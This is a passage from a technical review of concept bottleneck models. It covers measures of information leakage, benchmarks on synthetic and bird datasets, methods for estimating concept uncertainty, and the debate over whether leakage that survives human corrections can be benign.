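A_corrected is the model's label accuracy when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. A_reference is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. Subtracting A_corrected from A_reference avoids counting errors as leakage when they occur because the label predictor is too simple for the task.

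They first compared pairs of models that accuracy alone cannot distinguish. In the synthetic task based on three random numbers, a model that passed on probabilities had 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% label accuracy, while one that passed on logits had 99.5% and 99.1%. Their intervention scores were 0 and 0.301, respectively, so the logit model lost 30 points relative to the reference. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs tested.

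The broader test used 60 or 70 trained models per dataset, with different values of λ. The table gives the correlation between each leakage score and the damage from interventions. It includes an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which uses small networks trained to predict each true concept from the units for the other concepts.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, concepts weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
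| Simple shapes (dSprites), unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Shapes3d, unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Random numbers, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Simple shapes, related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3d, related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL predicts the damage better than OIS in every row. Parisini and colleagues claim the same for ICL, but their figures show it ahead in only three of the six rows. They also describe CTL's correlation as significant on every dataset, although its p-value in the fourth row is 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 limit. OIS has two other weaknesses. It was clearly above zero even for hard models, and its value changed a lot when they recomputed it for the same model.

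Squaring the correlations shows that CTL accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in intervention damage. This relationship is strong enough to help choose between models but too weak to establish that a particular model is safe to correct. Much of the correlation may also come from λ, since a low λ both raises leakage and damages interventions. The scores might therefore be less informative for comparing models with the same λ. All six datasets are also synthetic.

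### A benchmark where a near-zero score means little

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applied the CTL and ICL scores to newer designs, using pictures of fictional robots. The label is one of two robot types, and the concepts are body parts such as a round head or antennae. Because a known rule generates the labels, researchers can test what happens when a concept is missing. In the version reported here, the training pictures contained six kinds of foot, each with an entry in the concept list, and the test pictures contained ten.

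The comparison includes a standard CBM and three other designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector, and ProbCBM represents it with a probability distribution over such vectors. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The scores come from a single training run.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after thresholding its own concepts |
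|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM leaks least by these scores. But Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, until somebody intervenes. Its concept outputs reveal little extra about the label because the label prediction doesn't require that information to pass through them. A low score is reassuring only if the label prediction depends on the units that the score measures.

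The same caution applies to CEM. Its label predictor receives vectors, and Parisini and colleagues found that information can move from the probabilities into these vectors. As they strengthened concept training, the CTL and ICL of a CEM's probabilities fell, while its vectors contained more information about the other concepts. They also warn against subtracting the information in a true binary concept from the information in a vector, because the two estimates have different biases. If the benchmark's score for CEM is based on probabilities, it may miss most of the leakage. If it is based on vectors, it isn't directly comparable with the score for the standard CBM.

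The standard CBM's score of 0.052 can't come from the label loss rewarding a code hidden in the concept predictions, because Skirzyński and colleagues trained the model's two parts separately. A more likely cause is that some feet match none of the six foot concepts, so the true values of all six are 0 whether the foot is pointed or flat. A detector for pointed feet may still respond slightly more to the pointed ones among them, and the difference between pointed and flat feet helps predict the robot's type.

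The last column of the table gives the results of a different test. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's concept outputs with the model's own thresholded answers, so no concept switched between present and absent. Any drop in accuracy must therefore come from losing the information in the outputs beyond those yes-or-no answers. The figures are averages over different numbers of replaced concepts. They cover only the robots whose label seemed likely to change, so they overstate the effect on all robots.

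This test doesn't need true concept labels, so it is practical for models whose concepts come from a language model. On one such set of concepts, replacing the outputs with the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, exactly as much as replacing them with the correct answers. Corrections therefore lowered accuracy there because they overwrote information in the original outputs. However, an intervention on these models sets each concept's score to an extreme value from training, so unfamiliar combinations of values could also contribute to the drop.

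A large drop in accuracy from thresholding doesn't always mean that corrections are harmful, either. In the table, CEM lost 18.0 points with its own thresholded answers, but supplying the true values raised its accuracy by 9.3 points because the correct concepts helped more than the lost information hurt. True values lowered ProbCBM's accuracy by 6.7 points because the correct concepts didn't make up for the lost information.

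### When doubt about a concept predicts the label

The OverlappingBlobs dataset of Lockhart and colleagues shows that none of these measures can settle whether the extra information in soft labels is leakage or honest uncertainty. Its class label is 0 where the concept is ambiguous and 1 where it is clearly present or clearly absent, so soft concept labels predict the class almost perfectly, while thresholded ones do no better than chance.

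Marginalisation doesn't help here. Because the true concept says nothing about the label, a label predictor trained on true values learns a probability of 0.5 for label 1 in both cases. If p is the probability of the concept, the averaged prediction is

p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5,

whatever p is. With a finite training set, the two learned values will differ slightly from 0.5, and these accidents can push the accuracy of one run above or below chance, but they favour neither direction on average. More generally, the marginalised prediction for one concept is a straight line in p. Recognising ambiguity would require a curve that is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle, which no label predictor of this kind can produce.

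Passing on the probability solves the problem, but it counts as leakage by every measure above. In an ideal version of the dataset, with equally common labels, knowing the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and the soft concept label removes it. I(y; ĉ | c) is then 1 bit, its maximum, while CTL is 1 and Λ is 0.5. The vote share from Monte Carlo dropout predicted the label with 95.2% accuracy, so it must carry at least about 0.72 bits of information about the label, all of which counts as leakage.

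On one reading, that verdict is correct. A CBM is meant to explain the label by properties of the input. If it outputs "pointed beak: 0.5" and predicts a species, a reader will assume that the species has something to do with pointed beaks, but here it doesn't. Corrections also reduce accuracy. When a person looks more closely and supplies the true value, the soft label changes from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and the model switches to label 1. If someone corrected every point, accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to 50%. S_int would not detect this drop, because a label predictor trained on the true concepts would also score 50%.

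The opposing reading is that nothing has leaked. A probability of 0.5 means that the concept is present in half of such cases, which anyone can read from the output, and the label depends on that uncertainty. For example, a clinic might send patients for a second scan when it is unclear whether a bone spur is present. A model that learned this rule would be using the uncertainty as a doctor would, and removing the uncertainty would make the model worse without reducing leakage.

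Under the second reading, leakage can be measured as I(y; ĉ | c, q), the information about y that the soft label ĉ adds to both the true concept c and the honest probability q. Here q is the true probability of the concept given the input, so an ideal predictor would output ĉ = q. None of the leakage papers above uses this measure, but it makes the disagreement precise. The table applies both measures to idealised versions of four earlier examples.

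| Example | Information added to the true concept | Information added to the true concept and q |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (0.97 and 0.93 for animals that all have fur) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Blobs (distance from a clear boundary) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Long beaks (ticked for 73% and 98%) | 0.89 bits | 0 bits |
| OverlappingBlobs | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both measures count the first two examples as leakage, because the concept is not in doubt and the differences between probabilities carry no real information about it. They give different results for the other two. Anyone who exempts OverlappingBlobs because its probabilities are calibrated must also exempt the long beaks, where two calibrated probabilities identify the species perfectly. This is a serious objection to the second reading, since a person who sees 0.73 and 0.98 would probably not guess that the model is using them as a measure of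 beak length.

Finding q is also difficult because it requires many judgements of the same input, and CUB has one annotator per photograph. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's woodpecker case study shows that whether a probability counts as leakage can depend on whose judgements are used. Their tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by the true concepts, so it split on the calibrated probability of a solid breast pattern, with a cutoff at 70%. They count this as leakage, but they consider such rules easy to understand and let the user decide whether to allow them. CUB's species vote gives both birds the same label for that concept, so the difference in probability is leakage by either measure. If people judged each photograph separately, they might well disagree more often about the red-bellied bird, and the model's output would then reflect honest uncertainty.

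Doubt can also come from the model rather than the picture. If a species is rare in the training data, the concept predictor may be less certain about all its features, even those anyone could see. A label predictor could then learn that widespread doubt indicates the rare species. An annotator would be certain about the same photographs, so q would be close to 0 or 1, and the measure that includes q would correctly count the difference as leakage.

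When the input itself is ambiguous, a designer can avoid the dispute by making the ambiguity a concept. Adding the concept "it is unclear whether the beak is pointed" would make the label in OverlappingBlobs depend on a true concept value. I(y; ĉ | c) would then fall to zero, a binary bottleneck would be enough, and a person could correct the new concept like any other. This requires an extra annotation for each concept that might be unclear. CUB's workers already recorded how certain they were of each answer, so some datasets already contain data that could be used for these annotations.

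## Estimating concept uncertainty and putting it to use

Most researchers have the model estimate its own uncertainty about each concept, rather than annotating ambiguity as a separate concept. A radiologist who sees only ten hard labels for a knee can't tell which were close calls. If she also sees how uncertain each one is, she can check the most doubtful concept first. The clinic can also set the model to abstain, send the x-ray to a specialist, or list several possible grades when uncertainty is too high.

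None of these uses requires the label predictor to receive the uncertainty. A program could pass hard labels to the predictor and show the probabilities only to the radiologist. Most of the methods below pass on soft labels, so they can still leak information.

### Two reasons for a probability of 0.5

A concept prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there are gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

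Suppose five concept predictors, trained from different random starting points, estimate whether the bird in each of two photographs has a pointed beak. In the first, the bird faces the camera, which hides the shape of its beak. In the second, the beak is clearly visible, but the training data contained no birds of that species.

| Photograph | Five estimates | Average | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p |
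|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak facing the camera | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar species | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.162 |

A user who sees only the average gets 0.5 for both birds, although the two need different responses. Training on more photographs of the unfamiliar species would help with the bird of that species, and anyone looking at its picture could easily give the answer. For the bird facing the camera, a person would also have to guess, and only another photograph would help.

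The last two columns separate the cases because p(1 − p) measures ambiguity and the variance measures disagreement between the networks. However, disagreement is an imperfect sign of ignorance, because five networks that learned the same mistake will agree.

### A distribution for each concept

In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), an early method for estimating concept uncertainty. Given a photograph, it represents each concept by a normal distribution over vectors, and a wider distribution means more uncertainty. As Penaloza and colleagues describe it, the uncertainty score is the determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which in this model is the product of the variances of the vector's entries. The score is a single number per concept, so it doesn't separate ambiguity from ignorance.

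When Penaloza and colleagues trained ProbCBM jointly, it classified CUB species with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for a standard CBM. On the animal photographs of AwA2, ProbCBM was less accurate, at 86.0% compared with the standard CBM's 90.0%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ProbCBM's uncertainty on restaurant reviews had a correlation of 0.341 with annotator disagreement, slightly above the standard CBM's 0.298. In the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, ProbCBM had a higher leakage score than a standard CBM.

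### Preference-based training

Penaloza and colleagues propose a different training loss, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which they adapted from a method for training language models on people's preferences. For each photograph, the model still outputs one probability per concept. At each training step, it draws a 0 or a 1 for each concept from its current probability. Training raises the probability of the recorded label if the draw differs from it, and makes no update for that concept if they match. The method therefore treats the recorded label as better than the drawn one without assuming that it is correct.

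If the model gives the recorded label probability p, the ordinary loss has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the logit. Under CPO, a mismatch occurs with probability 1 − p, so the average size is (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the gradient averages 0.01 in size, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary loss, so CPO does little to make a fairly confident model more confident.

It also makes the probabilities cautious. Suppose a concept is true in 90% of a group of photographs that the network can't tell apart. The upward and downward pushes balance when

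0.9 × (1 − p)² = 0.1 × p²,

which gives p = 0.75, whereas the ordinary loss balances at 0.9. In general, the balance is at half the correct logit, which is what temperature scaling with T = 2 would do to a calibrated model. Penaloza and colleagues argue that CPO learns the true distribution of the concepts, but their own formula for the average update implies probabilities that are too close to 0.5. This may usefully offset a network's overconfidence. But it also means that higher uncertainty under CPO isn't necessarily better uncertainty.

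Their uncertainty score for CPO is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. For the bird with white underparts described earlier, it was 0.82 for the whole photograph, 0.53 for a closer crop and 1.00 when they covered the underparts. ProbCBM's score rose from 0.68 to 0.76 with the crop, although a closer view should make the concept clearer. They report that, across many photographs, CPO's uncertainty rises more than the other models' when something blocks the bird. This claim is about how much uncertainty changes, not how high it is, and 0.82 looks high for visible underparts.

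They also corrected the most uncertain concepts first. CBMs trained with CPO did better than ProbCBM on CUB, but on AwA2 ProbCBM overtook them after about eight corrections. Halving every logit makes predictions less confident without changing which concept's probability is nearest 0.5, so lower confidence alone can't have improved the order of corrections. The CPO model also started from a higher species accuracy on CUB, 80.0% against 76.6% for ProbCBM, so it is hard to attribute its better results there to the choice of concepts.

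CPO seems more useful for noisy labels. When Penaloza and colleagues flipped concept labels in CUB, more often where the annotator had been less sure, species accuracy was 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with the ordinary loss. Some of this gain could come from leakage, because they trained the models jointly, which rewards leakage, and they didn't test for it in their main experiments.

### Separate outputs for ambiguity and disagreement

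Mukherjee and colleagues designed CREDENCE, a CBM for text, to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A pretrained language model converts a review into a vector, and five small predictors, called heads, each estimate the probability of every concept. The heads differ in size and dropout rate so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the heads give "good service" probabilities of 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.80. CREDENCE reports the interval from 0.60 to 0.80 and uses the variance of the five values, about 0.005, as the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on cases where annotators disagreed or couldn't determine the concept, gives an ambiguity score between 0 and 1.

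The label predictor is a linear layer that receives the average, 0.70, but it can also process the interval. Suppose a label has a weight of 2 on "good service" and −1 on "noisy", and the intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 for "good service" and 0.2 to 0.5 for "noisy". The label's lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and its highest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. If no other label can score above 0.7, the prediction is the same for all values within the intervals. However, an interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability, and its width depends on the number of heads. The average width was 0.11 with five heads and 0.20 with twenty.

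The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators had answered "unknown" for about half of the concept labels. The ambiguity score's correlation with the share of annotators who did so was as high as 0.785. It fell to 0.356 without the separate output, the same as for five ordinary CBMs, and to 0.523 when the model was trained without labels for annotator disagreement. The best result therefore depends on having those labels. The variance between heads correlated more weakly with wrong label predictions, at 0.287, compared with 0.189 for the five ordinary CBMs.

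Mukherjee and colleagues then split the reviews at the median of each uncertainty score and proposed a response for each group:

| Heads | Ambiguity | Proposed response | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| Disagree | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Agree | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| Disagree | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

The model was more accurate on the reviews meant for a person than on those meant for automation. They explain that people may reasonably disagree about such reviews even when the model predicts the majority's answer. But many of these reviews probably don't mention the concepts. One is the single word "Disappointing", and highly ambiguous reviews average about four words, compared with twelve for the others. The overall rating of such a review is obvious, but no reader could judge the restaurant's noise level from it, so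 sending it to a person would achieve little.

They also report that correcting the concepts with the highest ambiguity raised label accuracy by 18.7 points, while correcting those with the most disagreement between heads raised it by 6.4. This comparison is hard to interpret because they describe correcting the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four, and correcting all four would give the same result whichever score ranked them. They found a similar contrast on a second dataset with 20 concepts (19.1 and 2.1 points), but that dataset has no labels for annotator disagreement, so it isn't clear what the ambiguity score measured there.

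CREDENCE takes about 1.4 times as long as a standard CBM to make a prediction, far less time than running five separate CBMs or 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. Its heads and label predictor are trained jointly on soft labels, and Mukherjee and colleagues report no test for leakage.

### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of class labels with a stated chance of including the right one. It needs a score for how badly each class fits the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes each class with a prototype, a binary list of the concepts it should have, and computes the score by summing the differences between the prototype and the soft concept labels. If the soft labels are calibrated, this distance is the expected number of concepts on which the input differs from the prototype.

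The three-concept bird from earlier had probabilities of 0.90 for black wings, 0.60 for a pointed beak and 0.20 for a striped belly. With three invented species, the distances are:

| Species | Prototype | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.3 |

The method measures the distance from each photograph in a held-out set to its correct prototype and sets the cutoff at the value that 95% of these distances don't exceed. If the cutoff is 1.0, the prediction for this bird is "A or B". If it is 0.5, the prediction set is empty, so the model rejects the photograph. When a new photograph comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its distance to the correct prototype is equally likely to have any rank among the held-out distances, so it is within the cutoff about 95% of the time. This is an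 average over all photographs, and the rate for a particular species can be much lower.

The next table gives the results for birds, skin lesions and RIVAL10, a dataset of everyday photographs with ten classes. The last column is the share of photographs not rejected multiplied by the share of non-empty sets that contain the correct label.

| Data | Rejected | Labels per set | Correct label in non-empty sets | Correct label in all sets |
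|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 53.3% | 1 | 95.0% | 44.4% |
| Derm7pt | 0% | 3.38 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| RIVAL10 | 5.4% | 1 | 99.9% | 94.6% |

On CUB, the sets fall far short of the promised 95%. The paper reports a set accuracy of 95.0%, but more than half the sets are empty, so that figure can only describe the non-empty ones. The cutoff was evidently too strict for the test photographs. The paper notes that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training, so one possible cause is that the photographs used to set the cutoff resembled the training data more than the test photographs did.

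The method could still be useful for abstaining, since the model was correct about 95% of the time when it answered. A logistic regression label predictor answered more often, on 70.5% of photographs, and was correct on 92.1% of those. On Derm7pt, the sets were nearly as reliable as promised but contained on average more than three of the five possible diagnoses, too many to help a doctor much.

The paper also uses the prototypes to choose which concept to correct first, starting with the one whose soft label is furthest from the correct class's prototype. This generally took fewer corrections than following the largest weights in a logistic regression. But it requires knowing the correct class, so it is better suited to developers studying past mistakes than to doctors with a new patient.

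*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* relies on sequential training to limit leakage and doesn't test for leakage. Its binary prototypes don't prevent leakage, because the concept values are still soft. In the cat-and-dog example, the probabilities of fur and a tail were (0.97, 0.93) for cats and (0.93, 0.97) for dogs. Minimising the paper's main loss on these values would give cats the prototype (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), unless a penalty on the number of concepts in a prototype outweighed the small difference. The model would then classify every animal correctly, even though its prototypes would describe cats as having no tail and dogs as having no fur.

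### When the person is unsure

The person who corrects a concept can also be uncertain. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 online participants to describe two bird photographs each, using all 28 groups of properties in CUB. For each group, participants selected the options they thought plausible and gave each a probability. A participant might, for example, give a dagger-shaped beak 70% and a pointed one 30%. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities.

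Most participants were reasonably well calibrated against the species vote, partly because they correctly gave zero probability to many rare options, such as purple. They tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely options too much, and a few were very poorly calibrated.

Collins and colleagues then tested how models trained on hard concept labels responded to uncertain corrections. They used jointly trained CBMs and concept embedding models. In one artificial task, the model counted the ones in a row of ten handwritten zeros and ones. The researchers had blended some of these to look partly like the other digit. Corrections became much less effective as they became more uncertain.

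Real uncertainty caused problems too. CUB's original annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the results depended heavily on which probability the researchers substituted for "probably". The results also depended on whether the researchers spread the doubt over every option in a group or only a few. With the new, more detailed probabilities, some corrections fixed a wrong species prediction and others made a correct one wrong.

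Training on uncertain concept labels helped, especially when the uncertainty was moderate, but it didn't fully solve the problem for the new bird labels. On chest x-rays, the models did better when the researchers entered findings marked "uncertain" as a value above 0 rather than as 0, the same value as absent findings.

Marginalisation is another way to handle uncertain corrections from users, though Collins and colleagues didn't test it. If a user is 70% sure that a wing is red, the program can average the label predictor's outputs for "red" and "not red", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, instead of passing 0.7 to the predictor as an input. Collins and colleagues mention leakage as a known criticism of concept-based models but don't test for it.

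### Telling a language model how sure the evidence is

A general-purpose language model can also predict a label from a list of concepts, without any training on the task. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) prompted three such models with the same written evidence, with and without the uncertainty of each concept, to test whether including it improved their answers. The gains are measured in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes.

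| Task | Stated uncertainty | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), 7 to 9 species | Annotators' certainty words | 2.0 to 7.8 points |
| Scenes (SUN), 4 classes | Image-text matching scores | 5.9 to 26.2 points |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt), malignant or not | Classifiers' confidence | 0.3 to 9.1 points |

Stating the uncertainty therefore changed the models' answers, usually for the better. The results of two models that also received the bird photographs changed much less, from 0.1 points worse to 2.1 points better.

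In a control experiment on the scenes, Chatterjee and colleagues listed the concepts in random order and assigned the same scores to the wrong concepts. One model, Qwen3-32B, had a macro-F1 of 0.39 without scores, 0.66 with correct scores and 0.46 with shuffled scores. Most of the gain therefore depended on matching each score to its concept.

The large gains on scenes call for some caution. The test set has only 80 images, and the prompt always listed the ten best-matching concepts out of 20, however low their scores. Without the scores, nothing in the prompt indicated that some listed concepts were probably absent. Listing only the concepts that scored above a cutoff might have given much of the same benefit, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

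In the skin lesion cases where stating the uncertainty corrected a wrong answer, the predictions of both models examined became slightly less confident on average, as measured by entropy.

Chatterjee and colleagues don't test for leakage in their main experiments. The language models weren't trained on these scores, so they couldn't have learned a private code from them as a jointly trained label predictor can. But a matching score may reflect the whole scene as well as the named concept, and a model given the score could use that extra information.

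## Incomplete concept sets, human corrections and the dispute over benign leakage

Extra information in a concept score is a flaw when the named concepts already determine the label. When they don't, a model restricted to the concepts is less accurate than it could be, so its designer may want the extra information. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a model can use this information safely. Much of the dispute is about how the prediction changes when a person corrects a concept.

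### What missing concepts cost

Suppose four equally common bird species each have a different combination of wing colour (red or black) and tail length (long or short), and "red wings" is the only named concept. Knowing whether a bird has red wings still leaves two possible species, so a model that uses only that information is right at most half the time, however well it recognises red wings.

A jointly trained soft model can avoid this limit by encoding the tail in the probability of red wings:

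| Species | Probability of red wings |
|---|---|
| Red wings, long tail | 0.99 |
| Red wings, short tail | 0.90 |
| Black wings, long tail | 0.10 |
| Black wings, short tail | 0.01 |

Thresholding these values gives the right concept label every time, yet the four probabilities also identify the four species.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured the effect of missing concepts by keeping about a quarter of the concept groups in CUB and a tenth of the concepts in AwA2. The table shows label accuracies. The hybrid is a soft CBM with a side channel, and the CEM is a concept embedding model, which has a vector for each concept.

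| Model | CUB, full | CUB, reduced | AwA2, full | AwA2, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The soft model lost over 14 points on CUB and 11 on AwA2, although joint training allowed it to leak. Each of its units has a single number that must both match a concept label and carry any extra information, which probably limits how much the model can leak. The hybrid and the CEM have more room for extra information, and neither lost more than 2.3 points.

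### Why a correct answer can make the prediction worse

Suppose a user of the four-species model looks at a red-winged bird with a short tail and confirms that its wings are red. This changes the probability of red wings from 0.90 to 1, which is closer to the value that encodes a long tail, so the model now predicts the wrong species. The user and the model's concept label were both right, but the correction erased the model's only information about tail length. If users supplied the true wing colour for every bird, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

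Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar pattern on AwA2 with nine concepts. Joint soft models whose training included corrected concepts started out more accurate than independent ones, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy.

A side channel avoids the erasure because correcting the wing colour doesn't change a separate unit that records the tail. However, information that survives a correction can also reduce accuracy, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They added random black and white pixels to test photographs. Even after they corrected every concept, the CEM was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, while the soft CBM was equally accurate on both.

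The difference arises because a correction in a soft CBM replaces the predicted concept value with a constant. Once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy. In a CEM, a correction selects a different vector, but the network computes that vector from the photograph too, so the noise still reaches the label predictor. Corrections in a soft CBM therefore erase information about the photograph, which lowers accuracy when the photograph is clean but protects the model when it is noisy.

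Their own model, MixCEM, uses the concept predictor's uncertainty to control how much extra information gets through. It represents a concept as

fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × vector computed from the photograph,

where H(p) is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the second vector disappears, and at 0.99 about 92% of it remains. On noisy photographs from the reduced AwA2 task, MixCEM's accuracy under corrections was up to about 48 points higher than the CEM's. The design relies on noise making the concept predictor less certain, as it did on CUB. A network that stayed confident on corrupted photographs would let the corrupted information through.

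Some harmful corrections have nothing to do with leakage. Shin and colleagues selected CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so intervening should have changed nothing. Instead, it raised the species error to more than seven times its original level. The procedure set the concepts of body parts that weren't visible to 0, so a photograph of a black tern with hidden wings lost the concept "black wings", which the label predictor had learned to associate with that species.

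### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the premise that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotating many concepts for every training example is expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Language models can generate concept lists, but classifiers built on these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests the lists are incomplete too.

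An incomplete concept set lacks some information about the label, so almost by definition a model needs another source of that information to reach full accuracy. The claim that designers should therefore allow leakage also assumes that losing accuracy is highly undesirable even if it makes the model easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to support this assumption. In a hospital, though, a designer might prefer to add the missing concept or send the unclear cases to a doctor.

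The third premise is that some leakage is benign. To define it, Espinosa Zarlenga divides what the model stores about concept i into a part that a correction changes, c̄ᵢ, and a remainder that it leaves alone, rᵢ. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, where r is the list of all remainders and the subscript −i means every concept except i:

- Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the true concepts.
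- Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label to everything else the model stores as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the four-species example, a side-channel unit that records only the tail meets both conditions, assuming the model predicts wing colour correctly. The unit supplies the one bit the concept lacks, and wing colour is stored only where a correction can change it. If the side channel also recorded wing colour, localisation would fail, because the label predictor could use that copy instead of the corrected value. The soft label alone fails the sufficiency condition because a correction overwrites the whole number, including any information about the tail.

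The final premise is that a suitable training loss encourages benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a correction loss to the usual joint loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y),

where g(x | c) is the model's representation of the photograph after every concept has been set to its true value. Independent training of an ordinary CBM minimises the same quantity, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained MixCEM with a similar loss.

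A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

The data fix the first term on the right, so the only way to lower the minimum is to raise I(y; r | c), the information in the remainders. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised, so it doesn't show that training will localise them. To argue that it will, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training supplies the true concept values, using them directly is simpler than learning to store the same information again in the side channel.

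One experiment gives this hypothesis some support. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the correction loss but no concept loss, replacing 22 of its units with true concept values whenever the correction loss was computed. The units' own outputs came to predict the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, well above chance but below the roughly 94% that a unit reaches when trained directly on its concept.

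### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main test uses 22 CUB concepts from seven of the 28 groups. It compares an independently trained soft CBM with a hybrid that has 500 unlabelled units and was trained with the correction loss. Both have linear label predictors. To compare how they use the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many were also among an independent model's top five.

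| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with correction loss | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without correction loss | – | – | 2.01 |

The figure of 4.45 comes from comparing two independent models with different random initializations. The hybrid with the correction loss shares nearly as many top inputs with an independent model, even though it has 522 inputs to choose from. It also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is hard to say why the hybrid shouldn't.

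This is good evidence that a model can leak heavily and still respond to corrections, but much weaker evidence for soft labels, because the extra information has a separate side channel of 500 units. A designer could threshold the 22 concepts and keep the side channel, and the argument would still apply. In the 2025 comparison, the joint soft model without a side channel reached only 56.5% on the reduced CUB task.

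The hybrid's accuracy is also weak evidence of how much it uses the concepts. On the reduced CUB task in that comparison, an ordinary network reached 71.4% and a hybrid without the correction loss reached 72.1%. The hybrid's 73.3% is therefore about what we would expect if the side channel identified most of the species by itself.

Some of the 26-point gap between the two models may come from the independent model mispredicting some of the 22 concepts, rather than from the concepts missing from the set. With 112 concepts, the correct ones can often compensate for a wrong one, but with 22, a single mistake may produce the pattern of another species. The side channel can make up for such mistakes as well as for missing concepts.

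The comparison of top inputs can also understate the influence of the unlabelled units. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, but these units have no fixed range, so a weight of 0.1 on a unit that varies between 0 and 50 can affect the prediction more than a weight of 1 on a concept. Many small weights can add up as well, and the top five inputs don't show their total.

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the correction experiments on other datasets, with broadly similar results. One was a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 photographs of each. For some of the models trained on it, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the side channel's units at random during training to stop the channel from memorising the photographs.

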